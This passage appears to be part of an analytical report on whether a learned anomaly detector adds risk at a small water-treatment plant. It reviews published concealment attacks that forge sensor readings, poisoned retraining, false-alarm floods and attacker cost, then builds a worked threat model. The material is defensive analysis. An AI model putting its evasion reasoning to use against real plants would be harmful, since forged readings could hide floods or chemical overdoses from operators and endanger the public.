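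When a detector triggers automatic responses, an attacker may instead want to set off the alarm. Suppose the plant's network-level detector blocks any machine that seems to be attacking PLC 2. Modbus doesn't authenticate messages, so an intruder could send suspicious traffic that appears to come from the SCADA server. The detector would then cut the operators off from the pumps, and high recall would help the attacker. If a process-level detector stopped the transfer pump whenever it raised an alarm, a single implausible level reading could interrupt the town's water supply.

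A detector with written rules can be turned against the plant in the same way. Snort, for example, can block traffic as well as report it when run as an intrusion prevention system. An engineer can work out from written rules which messages will trigger a block, but can hardly do this for a neural network. With either type, the company can avoid the problem by exempting the SCADA server and the PLCs from automatic blocking, or by having a person decide whether to block.

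A new network connection affects the number of attacks. Before the purchase, 60 of every 100 attacks on the plant went unnoticed. With both detectors running, 30 go unnoticed, or 57 if the attackers evade the learned one. If the vendor's remote connection lets in more intruders, the number of attacks would have to more than double for more to go unnoticed than before the purchase. Under evasion, an increase of just over 5% would be enough. This assumes that all attacks do equal damage, but an intruder who arrives through a maintenance connection may well be able to do more damage than most.

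### Unfamiliar attacks

A learned detector can also fail when nobody has tried to fool it. In *A False Sense of Security*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested whether three supervised classifiers could detect types of attack missing from their training data. They used recordings from a small gas pipeline built for research, with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The dataset has 274,628 packets, about 22% of them from attacks, which span 35 types in seven categories.

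Researchers usually split such data at random, so every type of attack appears in both the training and the test data. Kus and colleagues instead left out one category of attack at a time, trained the classifiers on the rest and measured how much of the missing category they caught. A Random Forest caught 97.8% of malicious parameter commands when it had trained on them and 2.2% when it hadn't. For malicious commands that change a device's state, a neural network's recall dropped from 90.3% to 6.3%.

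Some unfamiliar attacks were easy to detect. One category uses Modbus function codes that never occur in normal operation. The Random Forest and the neural network still caught nearly all of its messages, although the SVM caught only 54.1%. In another category, the classifiers recognised unfamiliar false pressure readings when the values were far outside the normal range, but missed most of those within it. An engineer could write rules for the same easy cases, using a list of permitted function codes and upper and lower pressure limits.

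Kus and colleagues conclude that these classifiers behave much more like lists of known attacks than like detectors that have learned how the plant works. If the water plant's existing detector uses signatures of known attacks, and the learned one has picked up the same attacks from its training data, the two will largely catch and miss the same ones. Together they would catch closer to 50% than to 70%. The study covers only one small plant and three classifiers, because the researchers couldn't obtain or reproduce any others. It also doesn't cover detectors that train on normal data alone.

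Guo, Meroño Penuela and colleagues (2025), in *KNOWML*, tested network-level detectors of that kind on 28 variants of three well-known attacks: two ways of overloading a server, and password guessing against remote logins. Existing detectors missed several variants completely, with F1 scores as low as 0%. Guo and colleagues blame the designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like. Kitsune, for example, relies on features such as packet size and variations in timing, so it misses attacks that don't affect those features.

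Their remedy is to have a language model go through publicly available attack tools and list their options. The resulting map of attack strategies then guides the choice of features. The detectors' best F1 score with this method was 99%, and their false alarm rate was below 0.1%. However, they were tested on general network attacks, not industrial ones. The improvement also came from giving the detectors knowledge about attacks, which they were supposed to work without.

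An attacker who picks an unfamiliar tool may therefore get as far as one who crafts an evasion, and doesn't need to know anything about machine learning. The 5% in the arithmetic could describe either attacker. In both cases the company is better off keeping the old detector if it catches attacks the learned one misses.

### Automated search, transfer and errors that are hard to fix

Someone who thinks learned detectors are especially dangerous could reply that these comparisons leave out what is new about them. A program can search for inputs that fool a model, whereas Ptacek and Newsham had to study how each network stack handles packets. An input that fools one model often fools another, so the attacker may not need access to the plant's model. When the operator discovers such an input, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining may create different errors.

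*White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) shows that automated search can also be used against detectors that are not neural networks. Erba, who describes the same work in more detail, needed between 201 and 490 lines of code for each of five detectors. Against mined if-then rules, the program identifies the condition that the current readings violate and changes the readings until they satisfy it. The method works the same way whether a person or a program wrote the rules, so an attacker with a copy of the plant's handwritten rules could use it too, and could do so by hand if the list were short.

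The automated search gives the attacker an advantage over crude forgeries. On SWaT, an autoregressive detector had a recall of 0.29 without concealment. Replay lowered it to 0.09 and frozen readings to 0.20, while shuffled replay raised it to 0.70. The search lowered it to zero. It took about a quarter of a second or less on average for each set of readings, and new readings arrived every second. But this attacker knows the detector completely and can forge every reading it uses. The advantage comes from that knowledge, which is just as useful against a detector that isn't a neural network.

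Erba and Tippenhauer report that forgeries made for neural networks work "surprisingly well" on other types of detector. In their results, the neural-network forgery cut recall from 0.28 to 0.07 for autoregression and from 0.47 to 0.01 for the mined rules, but had no effect on PASAD. This transfer makes the forgery more dangerous, but it also exposes plants that don't use a neural network. Attackers don't need transfer against a widely used rule set, since anyone can download Snort and test an attack in private.

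A stronger argument that learned detectors add a weakness is that their errors are harder to find and fix. To find out which attacks their classifiers missed, Kus and colleagues had to train each one 175 times, once for every combination of 35 attack types and five splits of the data. An engineer can see what is missing from a list of written signatures by reading it, and can correct a wrong tank limit by changing one number. An update fixed the Snort flaw. No comparable correction exists for a neural network that accepts a certain combination of false readings. Retraining may remove the error, but it may also introduce new ones, so the engineer has to test the whole detector again.

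Even so, the company can sometimes compensate for such an error without changing the model. The check for unusually steady readings in Erba and Tippenhauer's pair caught 99% of the attack samples with frozen readings, which had fooled all three autoencoders. An engineer could write a similar check by hand and run it alongside a neural network. This works only for errors that someone has already discovered, and each extra check adds alerts for the engineers to read.

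## What do these threat models leave out about attackers and plants?

The threat models in these experiments usually start with an attacker who is already on the plant's network and end when the detector gives a wrong answer. They define the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability only in relation to the model. An engineer at the small water plant would also want to know how the intruder reached the link to PLC 1, whether fooling the detector was worth the effort, and whether anyone closed the inlet valve before the tank overflowed. Incident reports, surveys and interviews provide some of this information, though companies that sell monitoring produced or sponsored much of the evidence.

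### How the attacker got in

In most of the concealment experiments, the attacker can rewrite readings on their way to the SCADA server from the start, but a real intruder must first get into the network. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the company's annual review, reports that 73% of all its incident response cases involved compromised logins for a VPN (an encrypted connection) or a jump host (a gateway machine), which staff use to enter an industrial network from outside. In SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), a survey of more than 330 security professionals by a cybersecurity training organisation, unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of all incidents.

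The next steps can take months. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* describes a 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, which says that over 70% of attacks on OT begin in office IT. The report also analyses 27 publicly disclosed incidents from 2000 to 2022. The preparatory phase lasted 185 days on average and produced about 83% of the observable traces. Each incident left about 430 such early traces, 205 of which the report rates as highly noticeable.

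Every week of preparation gives the defenders a chance to find the intruder without any help from a detector that watches the tank. Suppose the chance is 5% a week. Over 26 weeks, the intruder stays hidden with probability

$$0.95^{26} \approx 0.26,$$

so evading the process-level detector matters in only about a quarter of these intrusions. A threat model that starts on the PLC link sets this probability to one. The 185-day average comes from attacks that became public, however, and attackers whom someone stopped early in the office network are probably missing from it.

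Some intruders also skip the office network. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a 2026 SANS survey on AI threats in which 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial attack vector, up from 33% a year earlier. Another 24% named removable media such as USB drives and engineers' laptops.

How an attacker gets in also affects what they can forge. An intruder with a stolen login to an operator's workstation can send an "open valve" command, but the login alone doesn't let them rewrite the readings that PLC 1 sends to another machine. An experiment that gives the attacker both abilities assumes at least one further step.

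### What attackers did in known cases

Stuxnet, which falsified sensor readings, comes closest to the concealment attacks in the research papers. But false readings deceive anyone who trusts them, including human operators, so Stuxnet is not evidence that attackers forge readings to fool machine learning.

More recent attackers have also changed what operators see. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, US agencies reported in April 2026 that Iran-affiliated attackers had targeted PLCs from Rockwell Automation and Allen-Bradley, in some cases altering the controllers' project files and the data on operators' screens. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that an attack with signs of Iranian involvement affected the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota in July 2026.

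Power systems have a longer record of attacks. Dragos attributes the Ukrainian power outages of 2015 and 2016 to two groups it calls KAMACITE and ELECTRUM. It also says that ELECTRUM attacked Polish energy infrastructure in December 2025, and calls this the first large-scale coordinated attack on wind farms, solar installations and similar equipment.

None of these accounts mentions a learned detector, either as a failed safeguard or as a target, and neither do Cary and Cebul's descriptions of the 2016 Kyiv and 2017 Saudi attacks. The lack of a confirmed attack in these cases is only weak evidence that attackers leave such detectors alone, because short public accounts may not list the victim's security products. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which summarises the Dragos review, says that 30% of the company's 2025 response cases began with a "hunch" that something was wrong, and that in most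 cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. If someone evaded a detector at such a plant, the evasion might never be discovered.

### Is there a detector to evade?

Estimates of how many plants monitor their industrial networks vary widely, even in Dragos' own figures. SecureWorld cites a Dragos estimate of fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide, while Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) says 30% "have visibility". Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) covers a separate survey of nearly 700 professionals. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) announces a Takepoint Research survey sponsored by two security vendors and a trade publication.

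| Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | OT networks with network monitoring | Dragos estimate, in SecureWorld |
| 30% | OT networks that "have visibility" | Dragos |
| 46% | Assessments that found adequate OT network monitoring | Dragos |
| 13% | Respondents who claim full visibility across the stages of an attack | SANS survey, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| 31.5% | Respondents who report AI for OT network monitoring and anomaly detection | Takepoint survey, in Nozomi Networks |

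The 46% comes from organisations that worked with Dragos and probably take more interest in monitoring than most. Dragos also sells monitoring, so it benefits when coverage looks poor. The Takepoint figure is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimate, because together they would mean that more organisations use AI to monitor their industrial networks than monitor them at all. Takepoint's respondents were probably more interested in AI than most plant operators, and "AI" in a survey can mean anything from a neural network to a marketing label.

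If one monitored network in three had a learned detector, about 3% of all OT networks would have one for this kind of attacker to evade on the lowest estimate of monitoring, and 10% on the 30% figure. That weakens the argument's first premise, that plants adopt learned detectors, but it makes no difference to a company that has already bought one.

In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) say that AI-based detection is not commonly used in practice. To find out why, they held 18 semi-structured interviews with practitioners who protect industrial systems. The barriers they found include limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Practitioners also often struggled with work after detection, such as finding the cause of an alarm. We can't tell from 18 interviews how many plants have these problems.

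Diagnosis is hard with a learned detector because it outputs an error score, not a cause. In their 2024 poster *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer adapt eight methods that attribute a model's output to particular inputs, and test them on more than 200 simulated attacks on a chemical plant. They note that such methods don't easily apply to anomaly detection in industrial systems. An engineer at the water plant may therefore receive a correct alarm about PLC 1 and spend the next half hour inspecting the wrong sensor.

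Few operators have tested how well they protect the model itself. In the Takepoint survey, just over a third of respondents had controls meant to protect AI tools against manipulation, adversarial inputs or supply-chain compromise, and only 7.6% were very confident because they had tested those controls.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Erba and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.01 for their target detector. In a plant that records one reading a second, a detector with that rate flags

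$$0.01 \times 86{,}400 = 864$$

harmless seconds a day, or 14.4 minutes, before any smoothing. The number of separate alarms depends on how these seconds cluster. If they are spread evenly, an alarm sounds every 100 seconds. If they come in blocks of ten minutes, the engineers get between one and two alarms a day, or about 526 a year.

Suppose the plant suffers one attack a year and the detector catches it. Then 526 of 527 alarms are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of harmless ten-minute readings. At 20 minutes per alarm, the engineers spend about 175 hours a year to find one attack. Reducing false alarms to one a week would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

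Even one attack a year is a high assumption for a single plant. Waterfall Security Solutions, a vendor, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The true number is probably higher, since Dragos says companies often record attacks on SCADA servers as ordinary IT incidents. A plant could still go decades without a real attack on its process.

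There is some evidence of what people do with alarms like these. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study of industrial companies, three participants received an email whenever software detected a possible anomaly, and they came to ignore the emails because of false positives. These alerts weren't specifically about security. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of analysts in security operations centres, also treats alarm burnout as a problem that better tools should reduce.

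### Is evasion the cheapest route?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. According to slides from a 2023 talk on the paper, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

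They then obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the others and found techniques that people had known for decades.

So attackers outside industry do get past security products that use machine learning, apparently without studying the model. But the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would miss any page disguised well enough that the detector confidently called it harmless. On whether real attackers compute gradients, one of the slides reads "We cannot prove it (yet)".

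elShehaby and Matrawy later wrote that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view. Both papers rely on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so they add little evidence of their own.

A phisher who runs thousands of fake web pages can try many disguises and keep the ones that work. An intruder at the water plant may get only one attempt, and so has less reason to guess and more reason to prepare carefully.

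Researchers rarely measure how much money and effort such preparation takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count test queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first.

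A simple inequality shows when an attacker should bother. Let $p_1$ be the chance of success without evasion, $p_2$ the chance with it, $V$ the amount of work the attacker would put in for certain success, and $c$ the extra work that evasion takes. Evasion pays if

$$(p_2 - p_1)\,V > c.$$

Suppose certain success is worth 100 days of work to an attacker, and evading the detector takes 20 days. At a plant where nobody reads the alarms, a direct attack might succeed 80% of the time and a concealed one 85%. Evasion is then worth only 5 days, so the attacker skips it. At a plant where operators act on every alarm, the chances might be 30% and 80%, which makes evasion worth 50 days, more than the 20 it takes.

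Attackers therefore have a reason to evade a detector only if it works and people respond to it. If few plants have had such a detector, a company with a good one can learn very little from the lack of known evasions about whether attackers will try to evade it.

The attacker has other options too. Dragos reports that in 56% of its penetration tests, testers abused legitimate tools already on the network without triggering an alert. Ransomware groups encrypt the software that runs several virtual machines on one server, so operators can't monitor the plant even though the pumps still work. A process-level detector on the same server would also stop. This attack is conspicuous, but it requires no knowledge of the model.

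### What AI changes for the attacker

AI could change this calculation by making the extra work easier. On August 19, 2026, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 PLCs. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the attackers combined these scripts with open-source automation libraries to build tools that resemble legitimate monitoring software, which helped them avoid detection. The tools can read and write a controller's memory. The agencies believe the attackers are mostly exploring their targets to prepare for later attacks. ITPro's *An evolution in threat actor capabilities* adds that AI greatly reduces the time, effort and expertise such tools require.

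This is good evidence that AI makes attacks on industrial controllers easier, but weaker evidence about learned detectors, because neither account makes clear whether the disguise had to get past one. Plants could also detect some of the agencies' warning signs without machine learning. For example, a list of permitted machines is enough to catch a connection to a PLC from something other than an engineering workstation.

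In the example above, if AI cut the extra work from 20 days to 2, evasion would be worth the effort even at the plant where nobody reads the alarms. A cut that large seems possible for the programming, because Erba's concealment programs were only a few hundred lines long and a language model could probably write much of such a program from a published description. The attacker would still need a copy of the detector and a position from which to forge its readings, so AI would save the most work for an attacker who already has both.

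The SANS survey on AI threats appears to show that evasion is already common. Help Net Security reports that adaptive malware designed to evade OT detection was the most commonly reported threat, seen by 58% of respondents in the past year. Only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

The published summary behind the 58% gives no sample size. The page for the accompanying webcast, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), includes thanks to a sponsor, and one of the two speakers is a marketing director at OPSWAT, a security vendor. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what counted as "adaptive" and what the malware's designers had intended, which is difficult without a laboratory analysis. In the other 2026 SANS survey, only 34% of respondents recorded any ICS or OT incident in the past year. The two surveys had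 different respondents, and "saw" may include malware blocked in the office network, but the gap suggests that the 58% doesn't measure successful attacks on plants. The figure also doesn't separate learned detectors from antivirus software or written rules.

The survey's finding on write access is more relevant to the idea of an added attack vector. Among AI systems in operation at industrial sites, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. If attackers compromised that connection, they could set a pressure or temperature beyond what the equipment can handle.

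However, these systems automate or optimise production, and 37% of organisations run or are piloting one. If each of those organisations has only one system, at most about a tenth of all organisations surveyed have a system with confirmed write access. A detector that only raises alarms does not need write access, so the result is a reason to check how a vendor has connected its product, but it does not measure the danger from detectors.

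### What happens after a missed alarm

In most of the research papers, an attack counts as successful if the detector raises no alarm. In practice, people also find out about attacks in other ways. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, in which dedicated industrial detection platforms caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method. Respondents learned of the rest by other means. These figures cover only incidents that someone noticed, so they don't measure the platforms' recall.

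Sometimes the first sign of an attack appears in the plant. Dragos says that 82% of organisations lack clear criteria for when an odd event in the process should lead to a cyber investigation. An operator at the water plant who sees a nearly full tank while the screen shows it half full might blame the level sensor and order a new one, leaving the intruder undiscovered. But the operator would probably close the inlet valve first, which would prevent a flood even if nobody suspected an attack.

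The response can also fail when the detector works. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, describing a water utility where one IT person looks after everything from email to the PLCs. He presents this as a typical case but gives no data. At such a utility, an alarm raised overnight might go unread until morning, so an attacker would gain little by suppressing it.

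If operators can no longer trust the SCADA system, they may have to run the plant by hand. When the SANS survey asked practitioners about losing central industrial control, only 15% said their critical processes could maintain safe production manually for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% didn't know. Security chiefs were asked instead about a complete failure of office IT. All who answered expected the plant to keep running, 62% of them on temporary manual control. The different scenarios weaken the contrast between the two groups, and SANS also cautions that the leadership sample was smaller.

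Safety equipment that the attacker can't reach may also prevent the damage. If the raw-water tank has a float switch that cuts off the inflow independently of PLC 1, the attacker has to disable it separately or choose a different kind of damage. A threat model that leaves out the switch would wrongly treat evading the detector as enough to cause a flood.

### How long must a delay last?

A missed alarm causes damage only if the alarm would have come early enough to help. Let $t_d$ be the time from the start of the attack until damage occurs, $t_a$ the time until the alarm would sound, $t_o$ the time until someone notices the problem in another way, and $t_r$ the time the response takes. Evasion makes the difference between damage and no damage only if

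$$t_a + t_r < t_d \le t_o + t_r.$$

Suppose an attacker holds the inlet valve open and the tank gains 120 litres a minute. The alarm would sound after one minute. Without it, an operator on a routine walk would notice after 60 minutes. Closing the valve by hand takes 15 minutes, so the operators can stop the inflow after 16 minutes with the alarm, or after 75 without it.

| Free space in the tank | Time until it overflows | If the alarm sounds | If the attacker evades the detector |
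|---|---|---|---|
| 600 litres | 5 minutes | Flood | Flood |
| 6,000 litres | 50 minutes | No flood | Flood |
| 24,000 litres | 200 minutes | No flood | No flood |

Evasion matters here only if the tank takes between 16 and 75 minutes to overflow. The operator's walk is enough to prevent a slower overflow without the detector, and even a perfect detector would be too late to prevent a faster one unless it could close the valve itself.

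The range is wider for damage that nobody can see. If the attacker makes the dosing pump add too much of a chemical, nothing spills, and the first sign may be a laboratory test half a day later. Stuxnet's changes to centrifuge speed were also harder to see than an overflowing tank. Detectors are most useful against such attacks, so evading them does the most harm there. The forged readings may also mislead operators, which would increase $t_o$ with or without a detector.

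The surveys don't provide these times. In the 2026 SANS survey, organisations caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, a smaller share than the year before. But an incident may begin with a stolen password months before anyone touches a valve. Finding the stolen password a day late might do no harm, but if an open valve goes unnoticed for an hour, the pump room could flood. The evasion experiments don't provide these times either, because they report recall, which measures the share of attack samples flagged, not how soon the plant would suffer damage.

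An engineer can calculate how fast the tank fills, and a drill would show how long operators take to reach the valve. But security leaders required plant managers, frontline engineers and operators to attend only 58% of their industrial tabletop exercises, according to Help Net Security.

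## What would a complete threat model for one plant look like?

A threat model for the small water plant should start with the physical damage the company wants to prevent. Suppose the plant already has a network-level detector with written rules, an operator who walks past the raw-water tank twice a shift, and a float switch that cuts off the inflow without involving PLC 1. The company is considering a learned process-level detector, which a vendor would train on the historian's data and retrain every few months.

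### Losses, attackers and access

The company wants to prevent three losses: the raw-water tank overflowing and flooding the pump room, the town running out of water, and the dosing pump adding the wrong amount of a chemical. A missed alarm matters only if it leads to one of these losses, so it doesn't belong on the list.

The July 2026 attacks on water systems suggest that an interrupted supply deserves at least as much attention as contamination. LevelBlue, a security company, counts nine affected systems in Michigan besides those in Minnesota. It says that manipulating small field controllers can interrupt treatment, pumping and pressure management, but that Minnesota authorities had reported no confirmed harm to water quality.

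| Attacker | Aim | Likely access | What evading the model would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist with AI-written tools | Visible disruption | A controller on the internet or a stolen login | A position on a PLC's link and time to study the plant |
| Ransomware group | Payment | Office network, then the SCADA server | Nothing, since encrypting the server also cuts off the detector's data |
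| Patient, well-funded group | Damage at a chosen time | Engineering workstation, then the links to the PLCs | A copy of the detector or recordings of normal operation |
| Insider | Revenge or payment | Historian and the detector's console | Little more than the insider already has |
| Intruder at the vendor | Access to many customers | Update files or remote maintenance | Control of the next version of the model |

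AI may be giving opportunists some of the reach of better-funded groups. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from WaterISAC, the US water sector's centre for sharing security information, describes an AI-assisted intruder with no demonstrated OT expertise who identified a path into a utility's OT and began to pursue it within hours of entering the office network. At the 5% weekly chance of discovery assumed earlier, an intruder who needs one week to prepare has a 95% chance of staying hidden, compared with 26% for one who needs 26 weeks. But finding a path towards PLC 1 is much easier than forging consistent readings on its link, so the case is better evidence about who can reach a plant than about who can fool its detector.

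### The detector's role

The company in this example keeps its written rules and the operator's walk, and gives the new detector no control over the pumps or valves, because a fooled model does the least harm when it only adds an alarm.

The threat model should also include the simplest alternative to machine learning. CISA tells operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before they turn to AI. For this plant, that could be the written rule that checks the tank's level against the flows.

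### Four routes

| Route | Precondition | Effect | Same access, but no model | Existing safeguard | Test that would measure the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified readings | Control of a PLC's link to the SCADA server, plus a copy of the detector or recordings of normal operation | No alarm from the learned detector during a physical attack | Deceive the operators' screens, and any written rule that uses the same readings | Float switch, operator's walk | Repeat the same disturbances with crude and model-aware forgeries, with and without the detector |
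| Poisoned retraining | Ability to falsify stored readings, and retraining without review | The next version accepts an attack that the current one flags | Mislead engineers who use the historian | Network-level rules, which don't depend on the recording | Run one fixed set of attacks before and after each retraining |
| Compromised vendor link | A standing connection into the plant and a break-in at the vendor | Access to the detector's machine, perhaps also to the PLCs | Nothing, if the link exists only for the detector | Firewall and controlled entry point | Penetration test from the vendor's side, with the link on and off |
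| Flood of false alarms | Ability to forge one implausible reading | Engineers overlook a real alarm | Trigger ordinary level alarms or flood the old detector | Separate queues for the two detectors' alarms | Drill that times the response to a real alarm, with and without the flood |

The table has no separate row for stealing the model because, in this plant, theft causes no physical loss until the attacker uses the copy, most likely to prepare falsified readings. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, examines this kind of theft, called model extraction, alongside poisoning and evasion.

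How hard it is to falsify readings depends on the loss the attacker wants to cause. To hide an overflow, an attacker on PLC 1's link has to make the forged level and inflow agree with the true outflow. To hide a wrong dose, the attacker needs only PLC 2's link and one false value, the dosing pump's reported speed. None of the plant's three main sensors measures the chemical, so no other reading contradicts the false one. The learned detector offers almost no protection against this second attack, and evading it takes no machine learning. A chemical analyser downstream of the pump, with its own connection to the operators' screens, would help more than any improvement to the model.

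For the overflow, testers can distinguish harm caused by the model from harm caused by forging readings in general. For example, they could repeat 20 disturbances on a test rig and count how many the staff stop in time.

| | No concealment | Crude forgery | Forgery made with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the learned detector | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| With the learned detector | 16 | 10 | 7 |

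In this invented example, with the detector installed, the best forgery hides nine disturbances that the staff would otherwise have stopped. A crude forgery hides six of those, so knowledge of the model accounts for the other three. Even against the best forgery, the staff stop one more disturbance than they would without the detector. The model is therefore vulnerable but still makes the plant slightly safer.

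To counter poisoned retraining, PETRAS recommends documenting model updates and periodically re-assessing the model against baselines. The baseline should include simulated attacks that nobody uses for training, and the company should store them where people with access to the historian can't change them. In their experiments, Kravchik and colleagues prepared the detector to accept one particular false tank level, so the set should include false values of several sizes for every important sensor. A poisoned model could still pass if the attacker planned an attack unlike any in the set.

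If the pump manufacturer already has remote access through the same entry point as the detector's vendor, the penetration test may show that the detector's link adds very little. If the detector is the plant's first product with a remote connection, the test will probably show a large difference.

An attacker needs the least knowledge to cause a flood of false alarms, since almost any implausible value will trigger one. The drill can use the earlier example of a tank that overflows after 50 minutes when the float switch is out of action. Raising the alarm and closing the valve take 16 minutes, which leaves the engineers 34 to pick the real alarm out of the false ones. If that takes them 10 minutes on a quiet day and 25 during the attack, the false alarms are only a nuisance, but if it takes 45 during the attack, the tank overflows and floods the pump room.

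### Adding up the risk

Falsified readings and poisoned retraining can at most cancel the benefit of an extra alarm, but the vendor link and the flood of false alarms can cause damage that the plant would have avoided without the purchase.

Let $B$ be the number of damaging attacks that the detector would prevent if nobody interfered with it, and $e$ the share of these that attackers hide from it. Let $v$ be the number of additional damaging attacks that new connections and new copies of the data make possible, and $a$ the number that succeed because false alarms distracted the engineers. The added risk, in damaging attacks, is

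$$\Delta R = v + a - B(1-e).$$

Suppose 1,000 plants like this one would suffer 20 damaging attacks a year without learned detectors. The detectors could prevent 8 of these, but attackers hide 3 of the 8 from them, so they prevent 5. Vendor links lead to 3 new damaging attacks, and false alarms lead to 1. The added risk is $3 + 1 - 5 = -1$ attacks a year, so the plants suffer 19.

| Change | Damaging attacks a year |
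|---|---|
| No learned detectors | 20 |
| Learned detectors as described | 19 |
| Vendors have no way into the plant | 16 |
| Engineers also read the old detector's alarms first | 15 |
| The same, but attackers hide every attack from the learned detector | 20 |
| As described, but attackers hide every attack from the learned detector | 24 |

With these numbers, closing the vendor links or making the models impossible to fool would each bring the total down to 16. A real company would have to replace the numbers with its own estimates and weight each loss, since a wrong dose that makes people ill is much worse than a wet pump room. The formula assumes that the company keeps all its other safeguards. If it cancels the operator's walk, it has to add the damage that only the walk would have prevented.

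### What the frameworks contribute

Published frameworks cover most of the individual steps. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) helps the company describe the stage at which an attack happens and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker goals in its taxonomy concern the model, such as causing errors or making it unusable, so the company has to work out what an error means for the tank.

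MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attack techniques against AI systems in *ATLAS* (2020). The July 2026 release includes a tactic for avoiding "AI-enabled security software" and rates the maturity of each technique. Modifying an input by hand has the top rating, "Realized", for techniques seen in real incidents. Computing the change with full access to the model has the middle rating, "Demonstrated". These ratings fit the evidence from phishing, where attackers mostly use simple tricks.

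The same catalogue has an entry for flooding an AI system with data that triggers detections, so that analysts waste time on them. It rates this attack only "Feasible", the lowest rating, although such a flood takes little skill. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, doesn't yet list any countermeasure on its page for the attack, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*.

ATLAS also has a category for harm outside the AI system, divided into financial, reputational and societal harm, harm to users, and theft of intellectual property. A flooded pump room fits none of these well, not even financial harm, which ATLAS defines in terms of theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay.

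For physical damage, the company can use ATT&CK for ICS, another MITRE catalogue. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon for Industrial Cyber Defense* explains that MITRE built the catalogue around attacker goals such as disrupting a process, destroying property and harming people. Of the techniques it lists, alarm suppression is closest to what an attacker achieves by evading the plant's detector.

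The tactics in ATLAS still cross-reference the enterprise section of ATT&CK, which covers office IT, rather than its ICS section. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the enterprise section, while the ICS section gains techniques for execution and for command and control. The release also adds an entry on a campaign against US water utilities.

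NIST's main guide for industrial plants, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), is older and is in its third revision. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on machine learning, AI and behavioural anomaly detection for the fourth. That revision could connect attacks on models to physical consequences, but the call contains no draft text.

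CISA's December 2025 guidance makes the most direct connection, in a row of its risk table that pairs manipulation of AI data and models with effects on availability and functional safety, but the row omits the steps in between. The guidance recommends ATLAS to teams that use the enterprise section of ATT&CK, but that recommendation doesn't mention the ICS section. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit IT environments.

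The company therefore has to assemble the threat model itself. For a concealed overflow, it can use ATLAS to describe how an attacker prepares false readings and ATT&CK for ICS to describe how the attacker suppresses alarms. It then has to add how fast the tank fills and how long the operators need to reach the valve, which no general catalogue can supply.

### Does following IEC 62443 solve the problem?

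IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial automation. Under these standards, an operator divides the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and allows traffic between zones only through defined channels, called conduits.

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), argues that a plant that follows the series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that the operator has to allow each communication path explicitly, so AI can't communicate outside its zone without permission. ISA helps develop the series and has an interest in its reputation, but the argument can be tested on the four routes.

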